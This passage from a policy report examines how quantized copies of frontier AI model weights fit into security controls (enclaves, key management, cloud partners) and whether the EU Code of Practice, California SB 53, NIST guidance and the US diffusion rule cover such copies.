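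When the real model behaves unexpectedly, engineers have to examine its internal workings. The SL5 draft allows such research in a weight enclave, but only with tools the company has tested and signed in advance. A standard set could plot the errors in each layer and compare the outputs of the original and the quantized copy. For problems those tools can't explain, a few engineers could use an isolated room like the one RAND describes at SL3.

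The strictest facilities would be the least flexible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run trained models, with one-way data links and fixed software. RAND says they could be built now and recommends them for national security and emergency response, but acknowledges that the restrictions limit their general use. A new quantization format often needs new decoding software, so adopting one at such a site could take a long time.

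### Training at low precision

A developer can avoid a separate conversion job by training with low-bit weights from the start of post-training, as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek do. Engineers then don't have to get a conversion job approved or search for good settings afterward. But the training run produces a compact file, which needs the same register entry, encryption and expiry date as any other compact copy.

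Approving each copy individually would be impractical during training. DeepSeek generates practice answers with 4-bit weights, and the servers that do this need a new copy whenever training updates the model. Nobody could usefully review every copy if there were a thousand updates. It would be better to keep the training and answer-generating servers in the same enclave and require approval only when a file leaves it. This works only if one building can hold both sets of servers, since the SL5 draft doesn't allow an enclave to span several sites.

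### Copies at cloud partners and customers

The controls are harder to enforce on computers the model's developer doesn't own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe deployments on cloud providers' servers, in smaller data centers close to users, and on customers' own machines. Copies in the smaller data centers and on customers' machines are especially likely to be quantized, because quantized models need fewer GPUs and a customer is more likely to own one eight-GPU server than four.

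RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3 and above. It also doubts that standard cloud services can provide the isolation it requires at SL4, though a more specialized service might. Confidential computing partly solves this problem, because the third party can store and run an encrypted copy without being able to read it.

How well this works depends on who controls the keys. If the developer uses the cloud provider's own key service, the provider has physical and network access to that service and could in principle decrypt the weights. A developer that wants protection from its provider must run the key service itself or keep the keys inside the protected environment. It must also trust the hardware, which the provider can physically access.

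A partner that can read the weights can also quantize them to cut its own serving costs. The contract should specify whether the partner may do this and require it to report each new copy for the developer's register. But a contract didn't keep Miqu from leaking, so technical limits are preferable. If the weights are readable only inside an approved program, the partner can't convert them and has to ask the developer for each new format, which takes time for both companies.

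A developer usually can't verify that a partner has deleted every file and backup. If the developer controls the decryption key, it can destroy the key instead, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. This doesn't affect weights that a server has already decrypted, so running servers should have to renew their permission regularly and wipe their memory if the developer refuses. Destroying the key also can't disable a readable copy that someone has already stolen.

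A developer that accidentally loses the key to a quantized copy can make the copy again in a few hours. It can therefore do without backup keys for these copies, which removes one way to steal them. The original needs more care, since losing its only key could mean losing the model.

### Whether current rules cover quantized copies

None of the four rules discussed here mentions quantized copies by name. Most of them probably cover such copies anyway, because a quantized file still contains the model's weights.

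The EU's rules are the most detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the AI Act's security requirements. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must keep a secure register of "all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" for unreleased models. They must also prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices and protect the parameters in transit and in temporary storage. This wording applies to parameters in any number format, and "temporary storage" should include a conversion job's partial files.

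The code may have a gap because it exempts models that are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer might argue that a badly degraded 2-bit copy qualifies for the exemption even though the original doesn't. The code doesn't make clear whether the test applies to each copy or to the model as a whole. Applying it to the whole model is safer, because further training can restore some of the copy's lost ability.

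The safety and security chapter applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risk, a group the European Commission describes as small. Following it is optional, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), requires frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. Developers must describe their protections,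 but the law doesn't require a register or encryption.

SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine the model's output. The numbers in a 4-bit file seem to fit this definition because they are a less precise record of what training produced, though someone could argue that rounding, not training, produced them. The word "unreleased" is less clear, but it most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include those of a model that customers use only through the company's servers. Developers could remove the doubt by stating in their frameworks that they protect every version they haven't published.

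The US standards agency NIST is still developing its guidance. In their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson call for protecting "raw data, intermediate data, and AI models (e.g., model weights)". They mention low-precision formats only as a feature of AI hardware, not as a way to make smaller copies. NIST accepted public comments on the draft until September 25. The draft is meant to provide a basis for later security guidelines, and private companies would follow it voluntarily. NIST could explicitly cover quantized copies by adding that "model weights" includes complete and partial copies in any number format.

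The fourth rule, the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The department issued it in January 2025 but announced that May, before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The rule identified models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Quantizing a model doesn't change that amount, so the rule would probably have covered a 4-bit copy as well as the original. A threshold based on file size would have been much easier to get around.
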